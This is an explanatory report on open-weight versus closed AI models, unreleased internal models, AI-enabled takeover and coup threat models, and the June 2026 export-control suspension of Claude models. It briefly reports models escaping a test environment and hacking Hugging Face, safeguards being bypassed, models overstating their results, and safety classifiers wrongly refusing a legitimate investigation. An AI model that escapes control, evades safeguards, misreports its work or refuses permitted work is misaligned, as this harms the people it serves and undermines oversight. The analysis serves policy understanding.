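The biggest change is that the developer can no longer switch off the hospital's copy. A government order to the developer, like the one that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, would not stop the copy from running either, although the government could still order the hospital to stop using it. But the copy doesn't improve by itself. If its developer publishes nothing more, a model that is four months behind today will be sixteen months behind in a year. The hospital needs staff who can test a replacement, install it and fix it when it breaks at night.

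A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its data in the building, but it then has to protect the data and the machines itself. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, that includes checking the program code that comes with the model as well as the weights, because the sample instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page set the user's computer to trust and run that code.

The hospital also gains some control over behaviour. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. By the World Economic Forum article's account, leading closed models refused to analyse the records of the attack because their safeguards mistook the investigation for hacking, and Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 instead. A hospital can retrain a downloaded model in a similar spirit,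 for example to use its own abbreviations. It usually can't find out what the developer trained the model on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. (A Swiss public consortium did publish data and code with its model, Apertus.)

Access to an open-weight model depends on its licence and on having the hardware to run it, and licence terms can change from one version to the next. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted and the later K2.6 as unrestricted. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which a ministry's lawyers would have to read before the ministry built a public service on the model.

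### What it costs

Downloading an open-weight model may save less money than expected. In October 2026 Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this was the same price as OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A large hospital might produce 500,000 letters a year, each 1,000 tokens long and based on 10,000 tokens of notes. At Moonshot's prices, each letter would cost two cents for reading the notes and one cent for writing, or $15,000 a year in total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller open-weight model, cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.27 per million written according to an August post by Willison (2026), so the same letters would cost about $835 a year.

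To run a model itself, the hospital needs enough chip memory to hold the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up 167 gigabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one eight-chip server is ample. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 2,800 gigabytes. That would fill 35 H100s, so the hospital would need five such servers. The table uses round numbers for illustration and assumes that a server costs $80,000 a year, including electricity, space and the purchase price spread over four years, and that one engineer costs $120,000.

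| Model | Renting, per year | Self-hosting, per year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | $835 | $200,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | $15,000 | $520,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | $30,000 | Not possible |

Renting is much cheaper, because a commercial host keeps its machines busy with requests from thousands of customers, while the hospital's would stand idle most of the time. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the two options would cost the same at about 17 million letters a year, the volume of 35 hospitals this size, provided that five servers could handle the busiest hours. A national health ministry could reach that volume.

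The calculation changes for longer tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, cost an average of $0.94 per task in its tests, which involve much more work than writing a letter. At that price, $520,000 buys about 550,000 tasks, or 2,200 every working day. Open-weight models were not always cheap to rent in these tests. Kimi K3 cost almost as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.04, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04.

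A hospital that values independence more than having the best model has a cheaper option. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B matched GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the Artificial Analysis index, and its 27 billion parameters fit on a single H100. If a one-chip machine costs $15,000 a year and an engineer already on staff spends one day a week on it, the total is $39,000 a year. Renting Luna for the same letters would cost $1,600. The hospital would therefore pay about $37,000 more each year to keep its data and be safe from a remote shut-off, which many large hospitals could afford.

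### Why developers publish their weights, and why they stop

A developer that gives away its AI model's weights needs a reason other than payment for them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how open a developer chooses to be. In its two-period setting, one developer sells access to its AI model to a company, such as a maker of hospital software, that adapts it for users. In the first period the developer sets a high or low fee and decides how much to open up, including documentation and tools as well as weights. A rival developer arrives in the second period. Openness makes the AI model easier to adapt, so the software company puts in more work and its product gets more use. But published tools and designs also make it easier for the company to switch to the rival later.

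Experience pulls the other way. The more the software company has used one AI model, the better it knows that model's faults and habits, and little of this may help with another. In the second period both developers charge the same low fee and are equally open, so the choice depends on the cost of adapting each AI model to a given quality Q:

cost of staying = c × Q² ÷ (1 + k × Q₁)

cost of switching = c × Q² ÷ (1 + η)

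Here c sets the general level of costs, Q₁ is the quality (and so the use) that the product reached in the first period, and k measures how much that experience helps. The software company stays if k × Q₁ is at least η. The table applies the model's formulas to one of the paper's examples, in which the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5 and openness can go up to 1.5.

| Value of experience (k) | Developer's best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Second-period supplier |
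|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | Original developer |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | Original developer |

When experience counts for little, keeping the customer is expensive, so the developer opens everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When experience counts for more, the customer is worth keeping, so the developer becomes less open. When it counts for a great deal, the developer can be nearly fully open again, because a low fee leads the customer to use the model so much that it no longer wants to leave. A hospital in this last position would be locked in even though its supplier was cheap and open.

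If a law requires full openness, then in the last row the developer can no longer keep its customer, so it stops investing in the relationship and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Product quality falls from 5.4 to 3.1 in the first period but rises from 13.6 to 14.1 in the second, because the rival's AI model has become easier to adapt. The total of the companies' profits and the users' benefit drops from about 159 to 154. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

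In this example, the trap appears only when k lies between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range the model covers. Under Harvest the law changes nothing, and under Defend it always helps. The trap can also disappear if the customer can take its experience to another AI model, or if what the developer publishes is of little use to rivals. A hospital can make its experience easier to transfer by keeping its test cases and instructions in a form that works with any supplier. Paying customers a subsidy for each use of AI can also backfire, because in some conditions the developer responds by raising its fee by more than the subsidy and becoming less open.

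Xu and colleagues assume that the competing AI models are about equally capable, an assumption that fits routine letters better than frontier research. They mention that Meta's openness has changed. Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025, but in April 2026 it released a new model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. A month earlier, Grogan had called Meta's commitment to open releases "undiminished". By October, Nathan Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) listed Muse among the open-weight families, so Meta seems to have changed course again. A user who planned around Meta's policy would have had to change plans twice in a year.

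### Dependence on the publishers

Meta's changes of course illustrate a weakness in the commodity argument. Downloading a model frees users from the developer's control over that model, but they still rely on developers to publish the next one. The best open-weight models come from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. Interconnects calls adoption "brutally concentrated", even though many more companies offer open-weight models than closed ones. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot began selling access to the model almost two weeks before 4 November, the date it had promised for the weights. Moonshot could withhold the next version's weights for longer, either by choice or because the Chinese government told it to.

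Open-weight models also come from outside China. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, and Amazon followed with Ergo. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ministry that refuses Chinese models for security reasons can therefore still download a good model, but by Raschka's figures, doing so nearly doubles its lag, from 93 days to 177. The longer lag could matter a lot to an agency that defends government networks, though it hardly matters to a tax office sorting letters.

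Open-weight models still need machines to run on, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute. An informal estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in mid-2026, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. If that continues, the owners of machines will be able to charge more to run any model, open or closed. Open weights do make customers less dependent on any particular host, because the same files work on any suitable machine and customers can switch hosts without changing models. Small models weaken the hosts' position further, because customers can run them on their own hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

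### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer can cut off a customer who uses a closed model to attack a hospital, but it can't cut off an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. People who want some concentration for safety reasons see the lag between closed and open models as useful, because it gives defenders several months with the strongest tools before everyone has them. AISI's estimates suggest that this head start has been shrinking.

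Developers can remove dangerous abilities before they publish a model's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it. Maier adds that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were out. Someone with enough skill and compute may also be able to train the ability back in. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what an attacker could achieve by retraining them to stop refusing dangerous requests, and decided that the risk was acceptable.

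Defenders of openness reply that a new release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning what it lets attackers do that they couldn't do already. By that standard, a model adds very little danger if several equally capable ones are already available, but it may add a lot if it is the most capable open-weight model yet. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that systems like the one his company used against its attackers can fend off millions of other attacks. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He told The Next Web, in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, that a ransomware gang changes its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open-weight models at the time.

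## The models that AI companies keep for themselves

Low prices and open weights don't help someone who needs a model its developer hasn't released. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic's internal models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and Anthropic and OpenAI both used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic published the mathematics in full, but both companies kept the details of the weaknesses secret.

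### Results that outsiders could check

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Textbook methods take roughly n² steps for a list of n numbers and n³ steps for a network of n points. Computer scientists had long assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and treated this as evidence that many other problems were hard too. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

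The algorithm came from an internal Anthropic model. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens without human input. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement, offered to pay them and gave them access to the public version of Claude. The two had tried similar approaches before, without success. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm and found new uses for it.

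Anyone can now read the paper and build on it. Anthropic also published a version of the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so outsiders can verify them without the model. Outsiders lost little by waiting, because the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, and the algorithm's overheads are enormous.

But outsiders can't give the same model another problem, and price is probably not the main obstacle. At the $20 per million written tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5 in October, the session's output would have cost $320. That figure excludes the text the model read and any other sessions that failed, and the internal model may well cost more to run. Still, a university could afford many such sessions if Anthropic sold it access.

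In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation over the complex numbers has at least one line whose points all stay on that line. The invariant subspace problem, open for decades, was whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional kind most important in physics, similarly keeps the points of some smaller closed subspace within it. On 14 November an internal Anthropic model constructed an operator that does not, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026). Anthropic posted the five-page proof on 2 December. While working on it, the model had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI, so a company's publications can help its rivals' internal models.

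Outsiders needed only a few days to check this proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three separate checking programs had accepted the Lean version by 6 December. The audit also compared the formal statement with the original question, which is necessary because a checking program confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written.

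Published results are a poor guide to what an unreleased model will do next. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The model had made progress on a related problem, but Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

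### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They wrote that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

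A hospital that encrypts its patient records therefore can't test whether the weaknesses affect its systems, or decide which systems to replace first. It can only follow the official advice to move to the newer standards. The official notices were also hard to interpret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a separate notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after the US government briefed it, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Hospitals, banks and independent cryptographers had to take the finding on trust.

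Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES attack was harder to verify because it only made an existing kind of attack faster. Anthropic had little reason to hide attacks that could not hurt anyone yet. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people rely on today, so outsiders can check less about them even though they matter more.

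### How a lead of a few months could grow

Private models would matter less if a rival soon sold something as good. Rivals have done so until now, but in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that this could change. She starts from the need to use AI to defend against AI. Models now find flaws in important software so quickly that developers need models to fix them in time. She expects defence against fraud, propaganda and armed drones to require AI too, until every country's military depends on it.

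This dependence is tolerable while there are several suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, so a government that distrusts one can turn to another. Cotra's next step is that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in months will become a much larger gap in ability. The formula for comparing open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete shows how. With a lead of three months, the leader's models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

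2^(3 ÷ doubling time in months)

If task length doubles every 3.6 months, the factor is about 1.8. It rises to 8 if task length doubles every month, and to 64 if it doubles every half month. To keep the factor constant, the followers would have to shorten their lag as fast as the doubling time falls. They might do this by copying published methods or renting the leader's products, but they can do neither if the leader publishes nothing and keeps its best model for its own researchers.

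Cotra argues that there might come a point when neither human institutions nor other companies' AI could defend people against the leading company's AI. People would then have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude. If the leading company sold its AI to the government, the army and police would depend on one company, which might have trained the AI to obey its chief executive. If the company sold its AI to no one, it might use it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

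Cotra makes each of these steps conditional. She thinks there is "a good chance" that a company with a lead of a few months would pull far ahead once AI does research as well as people, but she stresses that this depends on how fast progress then becomes. Her conclusion also requires that the company can quickly turn better software into superior military force. Weapons need factories, materials and tests, which could slow the company down and give others time to notice.

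*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a few people, or even one person, could use such systems to seize power. Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their orders, and both can refuse. AI that could do this work would remove that check. According to the paper's summary, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are also at risk.

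Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could secretly train a model to stay loyal to them after an army or a ministry adopts it. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities that nobody else can match. Internal models matter most for exclusive access. It can arise because one company is far ahead of the others, or because a few people inside a company control how it uses its best model. If a few insiders have that control, a close race between companies is little protection in the short run.

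The threat they analyse comes from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The cryptographic discoveries suggest that internal models are approaching that level in one part of cyberattack, but we can infer little from them about weapons development or strategic planning. There is no public evidence that anyone at an AI company has planned a coup.

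### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, presents some of the best evidence for Cotra's premise in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The length of the tasks that models complete half the time was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, which make up a good deal of AI research. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

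OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed a growing share of the tasks its own researchers gave them. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

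These percentages imply a smaller speed-up than they might seem to. Suppose one team does a project of 100 equally long tasks in sequence, and agents complete 46 of them instantly. The team still has to do the other 54, so the project goes at most 100 ÷ 54, or about 1.85, times as fast. At the March success rate, the limit would have been 1.3. For a tenfold speed-up, the agents would have to complete at least 90 of the tasks. The real gain is probably lower than 1.85, because someone has to find the agents' mistakes, and researchers presumably give agents the tasks that suit them best. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten long training runs.

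In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal index of its models' ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI may have helped DeepMind to release models sooner without making them improve faster, or the situation may have changed within weeks. The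 October report is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested a harder part of research, coming up with a new idea. It asked two public models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

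These findings best fit a modest speed-up that is growing quickly, well short of the feedback loop Cotra describes, in which a three-month lead becomes overwhelming. But the METR figures and Epoch AI's experiment concern public models, and internal ones may be better. A model also found the 3SUM algorithm without help, an original idea that two leading specialists had missed. Invention may be easier in mathematics, though, where a model can check an idea by writing a proof. Testing a new training method requires paying for an experiment and waiting for the result, and more compute helps with both.

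The cost of using AI for research gives large companies another advantage. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Most universities couldn't spend that much on each researcher, even if every model involved were available to buy.

### Who decides inside Anthropic

Whether a lead becomes dangerous also depends on who controls its use. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the ownership structure that Anthropic set out when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly, which gives them less reason to put the share price first.

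On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold this share through a company of their own, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. This control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own, so they would keep it after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do.

The founders' control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it. People who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market will have almost no say over either arrangement.

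This structure protects the company from investors who might want it to sell a dangerous model, but it offers less protection against the company's own leaders. The trust can vote out directors who allow an internal model to be misused, but only if it finds out, and a loyalty secretly trained into the model would be hard to detect. Foreign governments and customers who depend on Claude have no vote. They can complain or change suppliers, but changing suppliers would not protect them from a model that the company keeps for itself.

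### When holding back makes sense

Anthropic and OpenAI had a strong reason to withhold their methods in December, because attackers could have used published methods to exploit the weaknesses before hospitals and banks had time to change their software. The companies argue that they test unreleased models to give defenders a head start. In September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had also limited the release of Claude Mythos 5. Axios points out that caution also helped both companies commercially, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public while trying to reassure governments.

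Secrecy of this kind gives people a limited amount of time to prepare. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside America are also doing research. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag public closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. They must be further behind unreleased models, so the two companies will probably be ready in time, but a hospital with old equipment and a small computing staff may not be.

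The argument for keeping an internal model secret is weaker if no one else could use it to cause serious harm. A company might keep such a model private to give its own researchers or products an advantage. Outsiders can't easily tell this motive from caution, because usually only the company knows what the model can do.

### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra suggests two rules that would reduce a company's power over its best models. The first would require AI companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. A university could then have used the model that found the 3SUM algorithm, and a competitor could have used it to catch up. The second would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something else.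 An independent party would have to verify that companies follow both rules.

Taken literally, the first rule would have forced Anthropic and OpenAI either to sell the models that found the cryptographic weaknesses to possible attackers or not to use them to look for weaknesses. An exception for dangerous abilities would solve that problem, but it would give companies a reason to call their most valuable models dangerous, and the independent party would have to check those claims. A company could also comply by charging a price that few could afford, unless the rule limited prices too.

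Another solution Cotra considers is to make sure several companies always have equally capable models. She thinks governments would find this balance hard to achieve, and that a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe and keep it under control. A developer with a comfortable lead can spend three months on safety tests and still be first, while one with a rival two weeks behind will be tempted to skip them. Her first rule could have a similar effect, because selling the best model to competitors would help them close the gap.

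The second rule avoids this problem because it would restrain the leader without helping its rivals. It would help most against a model secretly loyal to a chief executive, but it would protect people only as well as the law and its enforcers allowed. Linch, a reader who replied to Cotra, thought it more likely that governments would partly or fully nationalise AI companies and that the executive branch would control which models they release. That could stop a company from overpowering a government, but it would put the same models under a head of state, and Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state among the people most likely to use AI to seize power.

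## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the restriction was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

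### One model in two versions

Anthropic had been restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview for two months before the government intervened. The model, announced in April, was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use it. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, they were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It chose members whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools,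 so at most about one in a thousand of them had access.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers detected requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry, and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but a university biologist who paid for Fable 5 would have received Opus 4.8's answers to most of her research questions. Mythos 5 had no such restriction on cybersecurity. Both versions cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and Anthropic promised to use it only for safety.

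### From the letter to the return

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its compute suppliers, found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their report reached the government, which asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

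Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. Because the requirement took effect at once and Anthropic had no licence, it was in practice a ban. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

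Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, because an email address and a payment card do not show citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software, whose users Anthropic never sees. A mistake could have led to criminal penalties. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for every customer but kept its older models running, including Opus 4.8.

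Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. Fable 5 remained suspended. An annex to Lutnick's letter listed the approved organizations. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could also use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

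On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when to readmit them, although the law no longer required a licence.

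### Why answering a foreigner's question might be an export

An export control bars sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most of the controls on civilian technology with military uses. Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country. If an American company gives controlled designs to a French engineer in Boston, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. The deemed export rule does not cover sharing technology with American citizens or permanent residents.

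Early accounts of the legal basis were partly guesswork because the government had not published the letter. After Bloomberg published it on 16 June, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified the same two provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. BIS uses a private notice called an "is informed" letter, which binds one company immediately and needs no public consultation.

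News reports differed on Lutnick's reasons because he named a risk, as the regulation requires, but gave no facts to support it. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, reported that he feared foreign military intelligence would use the models.

The order went well beyond the usual reach of these powers. The regulation on military intelligence applies to a short list of countries, but the order applied to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. Fable 5 is a closed model, so its users access it remotely and never receive the weights. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access,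 which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The first of two arguments in the government's favour is that access can transfer technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unlikely to persuade a court. BIS's rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the US a program they can run as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

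Rozenshtein suggests the other argument, that an answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build something controlled, such as a hacking tool. That would justify blocking dangerous answers. It would justify blocking all answers only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest, so the legal question depends on how serious the bypass was, which is disputed. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the order a week later.

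Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues convincingly in *The Anthropic episode* that the order singled out foreigners because officials wanted the models off for everyone but had no law that would do this quickly. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad and a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to make companies produce things. No agency can recall an AI model as the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medicine. Export controls could take effect the same evening, but they distinguish between Americans and foreigners.

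Nationality is a poor test of whether someone is dangerous. As written, the order left an American criminal free to use Fable 5 but barred a French hospital's security team. The team would probably have lost access under any order that covered the whole model, but a rule based on conduct could have let it back in early. The 26 June list of readmitted institutions included only US ones.

### Who lost access

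The table shows who could use the models at each stage.

| Period in 2026 | Fable models | Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| April to 8 June | Not yet released | Mythos Preview: about 50 organisations, then about 200 |
| 9 to 12 June | General public | Mythos 5: organisations that already had Preview |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | Mythos 5: no customers. Some organisations kept Preview |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Mythos 5: more than 100 approved US institutions |
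| From 1 July | General public | Mythos 5: approved US institutions, later some foreign bodies |
| Late November | General public | Mythos 5.2: organisations that Anthropic has vetted |

The industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they still had access to Mythos Preview during the suspension (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The order named only the two newer models. Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so these companies lost little, and a model with similar hacking abilities remained in use.

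Anthropic had offered to let the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, into Glasswing, but the two sides were still negotiating terms when the order arrived, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. Some reports wrongly said that ENISA had lost access. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. By then it already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, so competition between suppliers had given it an alternative.

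ENISA got access to Mythos 5 but not to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Anthropic reportedly also withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This happened more than two months after the export controls ended, so foreign public bodies could still be one version behind without any order from Washington.

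There is little record of harm to hospitals, universities or companies outside the United States. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, said "British hospitals were piloting" the model, but in the statement Bracy quotes, he names no hospital and describes no effect on patients. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for a hospital to build it into routine care. Anyone who had used Opus 4.8 the week before could go back to it.

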